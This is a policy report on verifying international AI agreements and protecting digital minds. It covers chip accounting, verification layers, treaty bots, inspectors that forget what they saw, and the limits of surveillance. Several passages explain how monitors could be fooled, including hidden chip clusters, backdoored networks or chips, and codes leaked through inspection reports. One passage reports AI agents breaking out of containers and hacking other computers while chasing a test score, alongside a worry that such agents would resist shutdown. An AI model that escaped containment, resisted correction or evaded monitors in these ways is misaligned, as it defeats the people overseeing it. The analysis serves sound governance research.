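The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material is alarming. It uses "significant quantities", the approximate amounts that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, because it could quickly be turned into a weapon. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

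Accounting works less well at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8 tonnes a year, so a 1% error amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium had stuck to the equipment at a Japanese fuel plant. Nobody had stolen it, but the accounts alone were not enough to prove that.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

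Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a secret uranium enrichment programme that had employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no right to enter before the war. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

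The hidden programme did not depend on declared material, so it did not show up in the declared accounts. Iraq also began a crash effort in 1990 to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel, which inspectors checked only about twice a year, but the war interrupted this work.

In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 countries have since brought into force. These countries must declare their uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of enrichment equipment, as well as their nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice, often 24 hours, and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

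Better detection doesn't guarantee compliance. In 1992 the IAEA found evidence in samples that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea refused. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Chemicals with ordinary uses

Few private companies need plutonium, but millions of people use AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has to cover materials with widespread civilian uses. Factories use millions of tonnes of phosgene, one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, to make plastics each year. The convention therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so a company may make phosgene for plastics but not for weapons.

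The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists. The tightest limits apply to nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Factories that make large amounts of widely used chemicals such as phosgene must declare them and accept occasional inspections. In a typical year before the pandemic, inspectors visited about 240 of nearly 5,000 eligible industrial sites.

Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. The host may cover up equipment or switch off screens to protect unrelated secrets, but it can't refuse the visit. As of 2025, no member had asked for one, perhaps because a failed accusation would be embarrassing and might prompt a counter-accusation.

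Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023. The convention was less effective against undeclared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later blamed its forces for further chemical attacks, including one with sarin in 2017.

A treaty on digital minds could work like the one on chemical weapons, allowing chips in general, requiring owners of large clusters to declare them, and banning particular uses. Compliance would be harder to check, because inspectors at a chemical plant can take a sample and identify it in a laboratory, but a chip running a digital mind that works freely looks the same as a chip running one held captive.

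### A million chips with 1% missing

Suppose a state declares a million H100 chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 10,000 could run about 31,000 instances of a trillion-parameter model, if every 16 chips can run 50 instances. At 40% of their rated speed, they could train a model with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 29 days. They would draw about 13 megawatts, and satellites might well detect them at a single site, but they would probably go unnoticed if spread over ten warehouses.

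A treaty would need its own "significant quantity", the number of missing chips that the parties consider dangerous. If that number were 1,000, inspectors would have to account for 99.9% of a million chips, or 99.99% of ten million. Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because they are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas inspectors at nuclear plants have to estimate how much material has stuck to the pipes.

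But chips break, and if 3% fail each year, the owner of a million would scrap 30,000 and could hide 10,000 working chips by claiming they were among them. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips and watch them being destroyed. They could check the rest by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. As with samples of logged work, if 1% of the chips were missing, 300 requests would very probably reveal it, but not where the missing chips had gone.

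The opening declaration may be the hardest part. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than 100 times the size of the hidden cluster in this example. China would also have a reason to leave smuggled chips out, since listing them would help American prosecutors trace the smugglers. An amnesty might encourage honesty, but it would reward past smuggling.

Ansari notes other differences from nuclear material. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them with a passive sensor. A thief can copy a model's weights, which is impossible with plutonium. Nuclear safeguards took decades to build, while AI is changing much faster.

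### Six layers of evidence

No single method is reliable enough, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each intended to be able to expose a violation by itself.

| Layer | Evidence | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | Some versions are common, but rivals could not yet rely on them | A supplier may have built in a flaw |
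| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needs development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use, compared with reruns of declared work | Needs development | Reruns need computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Ready | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Has precedents | Some people lie well |
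| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use | Third parties can't easily check it |

If each of the six layers independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 88% of violations (1 − 0.7⁶). But if the three layers that depend on people all failed together, because the same loyal team kept the secret, those three would catch no more than a single layer would, and the total would fall to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴).

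A hidden cluster is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With ten people, the chance is 10%. AI agents that do most of the work in a data centre could reduce the number of people who know, and these agents might be copies whose loyalty the government had tested in Shulman's way. The layers that are ready today may then become less useful.

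Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to operations that use thousands of chips for several months. The scheme could help enforce a ban on large training runs or a cap on huge populations of copies. It would not reach an owner with 16 chips and 50 captive digital minds, so each state would have to police such owners within its own borders.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think that many of the best technical methods are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as data centre inspections, can often replace them. Ansari, too, rates physical inspection as deployable and well suited to a treaty. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release the most advanced models.

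Other proposals would stop chips as well as monitor them. Ansari describes a "Global Compute Pause Button", with caps on operations and licences that chips check offline. Importing countries may refuse hardware that a foreign government can disable, and the IAEA has never had the power to switch off a reactor remotely. One suggested remedy is to require several governments to approve any shutdown, but nobody has implemented a detailed design. Ansari would begin with domestic rules, add agreements between pairs of states, and leave a worldwide treaty until the technology is ready.

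### Why tamper-evident hardware may be enough

By Ansari's standard that tampering should at least leave marks, a treaty needs hardware that is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof.

Nuclear inspectors have relied on this principle for decades. The IAEA's traditional metal seal was a small cap that anyone could cut off with pliers. Inspectors photographed the random scratches inside the cap before using it, and compared them with the photographs when they took it back to Vienna. A cheat would therefore struggle to replace a broken seal with a convincing copy.

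Suppose a state secretly altered 10,000 of its million chips to hide work from inspectors. A random sample of 300 chips would very probably include at least one altered chip. Examining the sample under a microscope would cost about $9 million, which is cheap for a treaty between great powers. The state could lower its risk of being caught by altering fewer chips, but that would also shrink its hidden project.

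The method works less well if someone altered the design before manufacture, because every chip would then contain the same flaw and inspectors could not find it by comparing chips with one another. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. Inspectors would instead have to compare a finished chip with its published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

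Inspectors may also find evidence of tampering too late. If they come every three months, a state with 10,000 hidden chips has time to finish a 29-day training run and store the weights on a disk. It can return the chips afterwards, but nobody can be sure it has deleted every copy of the model.

### What inspectors would give away

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The inspections would have helped tell underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also have been used for spying. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a scientist.

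Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let a joint office monitor them. The office would compare records from the chips with an inventory and ask for access if something looked wrong. This would be easier to accept than a cap, because both sides could continue to develop AI. But the records that reassure a rival might also give away secrets, and better AI analysis would help inspectors infer those secrets as well as find cheating.

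The agreement also has to benefit both sides. Daley thinks a country would accept early warning if it expected any lead to be temporary. If it believed a large lead would make it permanently dominant, it would have little reason to warn a competitor.

### Joint inspection teams of copied minds

Shulman suggested a way for inspectors to avoid leaking the secrets they see. If copies of one superorganism governed each of two countries, each country would contribute copies to a joint team that inspects both. The team would run inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Every member would see the same sensor feeds and could raise the alarm independently. Messages to the outside would be short and public so that members couldn't hide codes in them. After an inspection, the team would be restored to a state saved beforehand and forget what it had seen.

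This would solve much of Daley's problem, because a human inspector cannot promise to forget a rival's weak points. Even short messages can leak some information. If each inspection produced a single word, "compliant" or "violation", 256 reports could encode a 256-bit encryption key. But about half of them would have to allege violations, which everyone would notice.

The team would still have to run on somebody's computer. A host that controlled the sensors could give every member the same false data, so their agreement would prove nothing. Each country would also have to trust that the program was free of hidden flaws.

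### Treaty bots

Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AIs that two parties build to enforce an agreement. A bot could apply terms that depend on judgement, such as a state's duty to treat its digital minds decently. For many purposes it would need at least human-level intelligence. Bostrom and Shulman think AI would help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them, since a bot cannot remove every reason for hard bargaining.

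They suggest that two distrustful parties could build the bot together and make it understandable to both. This fails if one side is much more skilled, because it could hide a "Trojan horse" that the other cannot find. Many governments have already failed to find such tampering in simpler machines. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The agencies had rigged many of the machines and could read the messages.

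Neural networks may be even easier to rig. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its behaviour will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even an inspector with full access to the weights could not in practice detect the backdoor.

Alternatively, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled party design the bot and the more skilled party inspect it. The less skilled party then need not worry that its rival built in a trap, but it may be unable to design a good enough bot. The inspector might also notice an honest mistake in the design, say nothing and exploit it later.

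Even a treaty bot that works perfectly might enforce a bad agreement forever. The American constitution of 1787 protected the import of slaves from a federal ban until 1808, and not even a constitutional amendment could lift that protection sooner. Congress banned the trade as soon as the protection expired. A treaty bot with no expiry date could have kept enforcing the protection. An early treaty on digital minds might class them all as property before anyone knew which were conscious.

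Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove the wish to reverse them. An expiry date or a right to withdraw would help keep an agreement between states reversible, but either would weaken the commitment. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty through its withdrawal clause.

### What the United States and China have agreed

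Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's official text still called it AI. The dialogue had begun by 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

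The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because even an inspector inside a command centre might be unable to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved the computer's.

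These agreements do not limit training or copying, and they give neither country a right to count the other's chips. Both leaders have reasons to want agreements that go further. Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control, and analysts told ABC News that an AI catastrophe or terrorist attack would threaten both countries. But the same analysts thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. Trump had told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the US government tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

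By Daley's reasoning, the United States will accept monitoring only if it doubts its lead will last. It has some reason for doubt, since the best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. But China has far fewer chips, and an American government that expects the chip gap to widen may prefer to keep inspectors out of its data centres.

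## Can digital minds be protected without watching every computer?

Treaty inspectors would look for thousands of chips, but someone who wants to torment a small digital mind needs only a gaming computer. The owner can start the mind from a file, mistreat it for ten minutes and then delete it. An inspector who made one surprise visit a year would have about a one in 50,000 chance of arriving during those ten minutes.

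The ten minutes might be much longer for the victim. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a mind running 100 times as fast as a human brain would live through nearly 17 hours. It could not call for help unless the owner had left it a connection. Afterwards there would be no body, and if investigators recovered a log, the owner could reply that the program was never conscious and nobody was harmed. Prosecutors might then have to prove that the victim could be harmed, which they never have to do in a murder trial.

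Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively conclude from this that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house such minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest something like child protection services.

The comparison supports part of their conclusion. Parents have a right to privacy at home, and officials can still enter if they have reason to think a child is in danger. But somebody usually has to notice the child first. In the United States, professionals such as teachers, police officers and doctors make about two thirds of abuse reports. Such people would not meet a hidden digital mind, so its protectors would have to search computers without a report, whereas child protection officers normally can't enter a home without one.

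### A rule that the host enforces

No government yet protects AI systems for their own sake. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, and legislators in other states have proposed declaring that AI cannot be conscious. One company's terms of service contain the closest thing to a protective rule.

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its models, including people who use Claude through another company's product. The ban covers only extreme cases. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research on the models remain allowed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026).

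*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the main means of enforcement is Claude's ability to end a conversation. Anthropic introduced this in August 2025 as a last resort for when refusing and changing the subject have failed. Claude will not use it on someone who seems likely to harm themselves or others. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) notes that the company has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations. At launch, the user could open a new conversation straight away, so the next instance was still exposed.

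Anthropic can also warn users, slow down their service or close their accounts. It banned 1.45 million accounts for violations of all kinds in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company can do all this without entering anybody's home, because the abuse would take place on servers it controls.

The rule restricts users and leaves Anthropic to decide how to treat its own models in training and testing. It also has no effect on an open-weight model running on a private machine, where the owner can remove any ability the model has to end a conversation.

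### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, thinks companies should not protect model welfare at all. Three weeks before the ban, Suleyman (2026) wrote in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AIs do not feel or suffer, and that consciousness probably arises only in living things. He also accused Anthropic of circular reasoning. Its researchers train Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and people then take the same uncertainty in Claude's answers as a sign that it might be conscious.

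The charge of circularity is strong and matters for enforcement. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself a 15–20% probability of being conscious. If developers can train a model to give that answer, they can train it to give another, so a court could not rely on a mind's testimony about whether it suffers. But this shows only that the testimony is poor evidence. Philosophers and scientists disagree about Suleyman's separate claim that consciousness needs a living body, and Bostrom and Shulman reject it.

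Suleyman worries most that a model that has learned to think it has rights might resist people who want to correct it or switch it off. He points to an incident in 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximise a test score, broke out of their containers and hacked into other computers. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had imprisoned them unjustly. That belief could well make things worse, but he doesn't say the agents in the incident had it, which suggests that keeping the idea from them is a weak safeguard.

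EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) describes Suleyman as objecting to how Anthropic trains Claude. A host could forbid its users from being cruel to a model without teaching the model anything about its moral status, which would address much of the worry about control. But Suleyman has said that Microsoft will not adopt comparable measures while he runs its AI, so a mind's protection would depend on which company hosted it.

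### Preventing minds or protecting them

A legislature that wanted to do better would have to choose what to enforce. In *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, the philosopher Bradford Saad distinguishes preventive rules, which stop people from creating digital minds, protective rules, which stop people from mistreating minds that already exist, and integrative rules, which would give digital minds a place in society, for example by letting them own property or vote. Saad uses "digital mind" more narrowly than this report usually does, to mean AI systems that matter morally for their own sake.

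Preventing the creation of digital minds looks easier to enforce than protecting them, because few sites could train a large model or scan a human brain, whereas a protective rule applies every time anybody runs a copy. But prevention has to succeed the first time, because once a mind's file is public, anyone with a suitable machine can run it. Saad adds that a strict ban in one country may move the work to another, or lead developers to hide the features regulators look for.

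Both kinds of rule need a way to tell which systems count as digital minds. In *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance*, Saad lists four requirements: a strategy, sound evidence, enough trained people, and good timing. A test for digital minds falls under evidence and is probably the hardest to supply. Researchers would have to agree on which observable features are evidence of a mind that matters, and regulators would then have to check particular systems for those features.

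The test would also have to remain reliable when people try to make systems pass or fail it. A language model can imitate almost any behaviour, so many researchers prefer to examine a system's internal structure, which the system usually cannot change but its developer can. If the law forbids deleting any system that has a certain feedback loop, developers who want to delete their agents freely will look for designs that work equally well without it. After a few years, the loop's absence may show only that a developer designed around the law. Agents that want protection have the opposite incentive, to acquire the loop or appear to have it. Companies could also influence the choice of test by paying for research that favours a convenient one.

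Saad suggests building systems that are easier to judge. If one person thinks consciousness is what matters and another thinks desire is, developers could make only systems that have both or neither, and the two people would agree about which of them matter. This would make an inspector's job much easier, but nobody yet knows how to build a system that certainly has consciousness or certainly lacks it.

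The number of digital minds is a further problem. In *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, Saad observes that digital minds will be cheap to copy but not necessarily cheap to protect. If checking on one mind costs the state a dollar a year, checking on a billion copies would cost it a billion dollars a year. Saad therefore thinks governments may have to limit how many digital minds are created to the number their inspectors can handle.

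### What animal inspectors miss

Governments already inspect private property to protect beings that can't complain. European law requires officials to inspect each year at least a third of the establishments that experiment on animals, and all of those that keep primates. An appropriate share of these inspections must be unannounced. American law requires a yearly inspection of every registered animal laboratory, but it excludes the rats and mice bred for research, which make up the great majority of laboratory animals.

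Farms get much less attention. The campaign groups Animal Equality and the Animal Law Foundation calculated that officials inspected about 3% of British farms in 2021. At that rate, the average farm would be inspected about once every 33 years. In the United States, no federal law sets welfare standards for animals on the farm.

Having inspectors on site isn't always enough either. In 2007 an undercover worker for the Humane Society filmed employees at a California slaughterhouse shocking and ramming cows that were too weak to stand. Federal inspectors worked at the plant but had failed to stop the abuse. The film led to the recall of 143 million pounds of beef, the largest beef recall in American history at the time.

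A later case shows what inspectors and insiders can do together. In 2021 an investigator for the campaign group PETA spent months working at a company in Virginia that bred beagles for laboratories. Federal inspectors recorded dozens of violations there, but the company kept operating until prosecutors went to court in May 2022. About 4,000 dogs went to new homes, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay more than $35 million.

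Insiders were so useful that the farming industry tried to stop them. Several American states made it a crime to film secretly on farms, though federal courts struck down such laws in Idaho, Utah and Iowa. A law on digital minds could protect informers from the start. That would help in large data centres, where staff may know what the machines are doing, but not with a single gaming computer, whose owner has no staff to report what it is running.

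Unlike cows, many digital minds can talk, so the law could require every host to give each instance a private line to the inspectorate. Some agents would make false complaints to gain protection or to get an owner into trouble. An owner could also train a mind never to call. The line would work best when an honest host was mistreating a mind without realising it.

### What the law allows inspectors to search

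Monitoring home computers would face constitutional limits in many countries. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search even the phone of someone they have arrested. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the court ruled that officers had conducted a search when they pointed a heat sensor at a house to detect a cannabis grower's lamps. An inspector looking for heat from hidden chips in a private home would presumably need a warrant too.

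Businesses have less protection. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) the court let housing inspectors obtain warrants for a whole area without evidence against any particular building. Inspectors need no warrant for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 the court counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. Congress could try to add data centres to the list, but it could hardly add everyone who owns a gaming computer.

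The court has been more lenient towards inspections that can reveal only a crime. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) it allowed police to walk a drug-sniffing dog around a car they had lawfully stopped, because nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding illegal drugs. The same reasoning might apply to software that reported only crimes against digital minds. But in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) the court ruled that bringing such a dog to the front door of a house was a search, and a program that reads everything on a family's computer is much more intrusive.

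### Caplan on tyranny that lasts

Legal limits on surveillance reflect a fear of how governments use it. By 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 people, and still depended heavily on informers. Inspection software would cost far less, and a government that installed it to find captive digital minds could later use it to find banned writing.

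Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He repeated the figure on Econlib (2008) and described it as a guess. In an earlier extract on Econlib (2005), he identified succession as the weak point of totalitarian states, because when a leader dies, the next one may not believe in the system. Isolation would help keep successors loyal, but a state that isolates itself falls behind freer rivals. Caplan therefore considers world government the great political danger, and any technology that solves the succession problem the great technological one.

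Digital minds might let a totalitarian ruler stay in power indefinitely. A ruler who became an emulation would never have to die, and could restore himself from a saved state if he began to have doubts. Shulman's police force of tested copies would remove the risk of a coup. *Stable totalitarianism* points out that no totalitarian state has come close to lasting dominance, and that one would have to defeat outside rivals as well as resistance at home. It also says there is some chance that advanced AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon make such dominance possible.

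Caplan's argument matters for protecting digital minds because a government with access to every computer would also have access to every digital mind. If that government turned cruel, it could mistreat far more of them than private owners could, and no higher authority could inspect it. The risk is smaller if several independent bodies share control of the monitoring and if other countries remain free. A world government would close the gaps between jurisdictions that Saad worries about, but it would leave no other countries to remain free.

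### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for accepting the risk. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there could be a black one, a technology that almost certainly devastates any civilisation that discovers it unless that civilisation has unusually strong means of control. For example, if anybody could build a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, cities could not survive even if only one person in a million wanted to do it.

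*The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes his view that states lack the policing capacity to almost always stop individuals or small groups from committing forbidden acts. One remedy he describes is a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear so that AI could watch for signs of such acts. At $140 a tag, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's yearly output, according to *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*.

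Bostrom does not recommend introducing the tags now. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and only describes what general protection against black balls would require. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes him as writing that the reason for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Someone who thinks a black ball is very unlikely and lasting tyranny is rather likely can accept his whole argument and still reject the tags.

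The argument is also weaker for preventing cruelty than for preventing catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt something terrible, and monitoring stops 99% of them. The monitoring has failed if each of the remaining ten could destroy a city, but it has prevented nearly all of the harm if each torments one digital mind. A rule protecting digital minds can therefore work despite gaps that would defeat a defence against black balls. A state could license and inspect the data centres, where most large minds would have to run, and rely on tips and warrants for private homes. It would have to accept that some abuse in homes would go undetected, as some animal abuse does.

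The remaining harm would depend on how many minds a home computer can run, and how fast. If one ran a single mind at 100 times human speed, that mind could experience a century of captivity in a year. If each could run thousands of such minds, there might be more suffering in homes than in data centres, and Bostrom and Shulman's case for monitoring home computers would be much stronger.

### The privacy of the minds themselves

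When police search a person's computer, she loses control of her letters and photographs. If she is a digital mind running on that computer, the search can also expose her memories and current thoughts. International human rights law protects freedom of thought without exception, but its drafters never had to consider thoughts that an official could copy to a disk.

Bostrom and Shulman would sometimes allow inspectors to go this far. They mention "mind crime", in which a powerful AI imagines conscious beings in such detail that they actually exist in its mind, and then abuses them. Protective rules might have to restrict harm done entirely within an AI's private thoughts. An inspector could not detect this harm without reading those thoughts, and could not easily tell an AI that kills a conscious being in its mind from one that only imagines a murder, as a novelist does.

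Asking digital minds to consent to inspection would resolve some cases. One might welcome regular checks that nobody was tampering with her, while another might prefer encryption that keeps out both owners and inspectors. But a captive can't answer freely. If refusal were final, captors would make sure that all their victims refused, which they could do by training them to reject every inspection.

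### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman propose using a digital mind to search private computers without exposing what is on them. This inspector would have full access to the machine, report whether a crime was taking place, and then lose its memory of what it had seen. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. Shulman's joint treaty teams would forget in the same way, but they would inspect governments, which can employ experts to check the arrangement, while a household would have to take much more on trust.

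Publishing the inspector's code helps less than it would with an ordinary program. If the inspector is a neural network, people cannot tell from the file how it will judge a case or whether its makers hid a backdoor in it. A captor could also download the inspector and practice deceiving it, as a gang could with a stolen copy of Shulman's police officers. Keeping the file secret would prevent this, but then computer owners could not check what they were letting in. A compromise would be to publish the inspector but have it choose at random, on each visit, what to examine most closely.

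Running the inspector on either side's computer creates risks for the other. If it runs on the owner's computer, the owner may be able to deceive it, as a state could deceive a treaty team, and could also alter its report or save a copy of the inspector. If it runs on the government's computer, the owner has to send everything to be inspected there and hope that nobody keeps it.

Apple has built something close to the second arrangement for a different purpose. Since 2024, its Private Cloud Compute servers have handled requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the servers' software in a public log, the phone sends data only to a server that proves it is running that software, and the server deletes the data after answering. This shows that a large company can offer such servers to millions of people. Customers still have to trust Apple's chips, and the system protects them from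 a server's operator, whereas an inspector visiting a captor would need protection from the machine's owner.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the secret keys behind Intel's and AMD's protected computing, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With such a key, an owner could fake the proof that an inspection program had run undisturbed. The program can also check only the machines it is connected to, so it would miss a hidden second computer or a mind the owner had deleted before the inspection.

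It is difficult to prove that data has been deleted, because anyone who controls ordinary memory can copy its contents before erasing them. Cryptographers have designed methods of certified deletion, in which quantum physics guarantees that whoever returns a valid certificate can no longer read the data. These methods work for data encoded in quantum states, which present AI systems do not use, so proof of deletion currently depends on trusting the chip.

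Even one-word reports can leak information, as the treaty teams' reports could. If officials can change the question each time, 33 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among 8 billion. The question therefore has to be public and fixed, and the number of inspections has to be limited.

Who decides what counts as a violation may matter most. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to its cloud against a list of known images of child abuse, and would reveal nothing unless about 30 matched. Critics objected that governments could force Apple to add other pictures to the list, and users could not tell what was on it because it consisted of coded fingerprints. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. The public did not trust the list even though few crimes are as widely condemned as child abuse.

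In principle the owner could replace the inspector with a zero-knowledge proof that every program on the machine complied with the rules. Such proofs still require too much computation for large models, and this one would need a precise mathematical definition of compliance. That definition could cover whether every mind on the machine is on the register, but not whether any of them is suffering.

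Even an honest AI inspector would have a troubling job. It might need to be as intelligent as a human to recognise cruelty, in which case it could deserve protection too. Its employer would show it terrible things, wipe its memory and send it out again. The inspector might have agreed to this, but its designer could have designed it to agree.

### What false alarms would cost

Suppose 100 million home computers can run a digital mind, and 1,000 of them contain an abused one. The inspector checks every computer once and detects 99% of the abuse, so it finds 990 victims. The table shows the results at different false-alarm rates.

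| False alarms per computer checked | False alarms in total | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 99% |

At the highest rate, police would search 100,000 innocent homes to find 990 victims. If each search cost $2,000, searching the innocent homes would cost $200 million. One check would not be enough, because an owner can start a mind in seconds. Weekly checks, each with a fresh chance of error, would produce more than five million false alarms a year.

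Apple had promised to wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. It could promise such a low error rate because its software only compared pictures with known ones and required many matches before flagging an account. An inspector of digital minds, however, would have to judge situations nobody had seen before.

Wrongly flagging someone can do harm even when the authorities correct the error. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, which held years of his email and photographs. The owner of a wrongly flagged digital mind might lose a colleague or a relative if officials seized the machine it ran on.

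A second inspector, built independently by another team, could reduce the number of false alarms. If it wrongly confirmed only one in 1,000 of the first inspector's false alarms, the 100,000 false alarms would fall to 100, and the two together would still find about 980 of the victims. But both inspectors would apply the law's definition of a digital mind. If that definition mistakenly included the characters in a popular computer game, both would flag the characters, and police would go to the home of everyone who played it.
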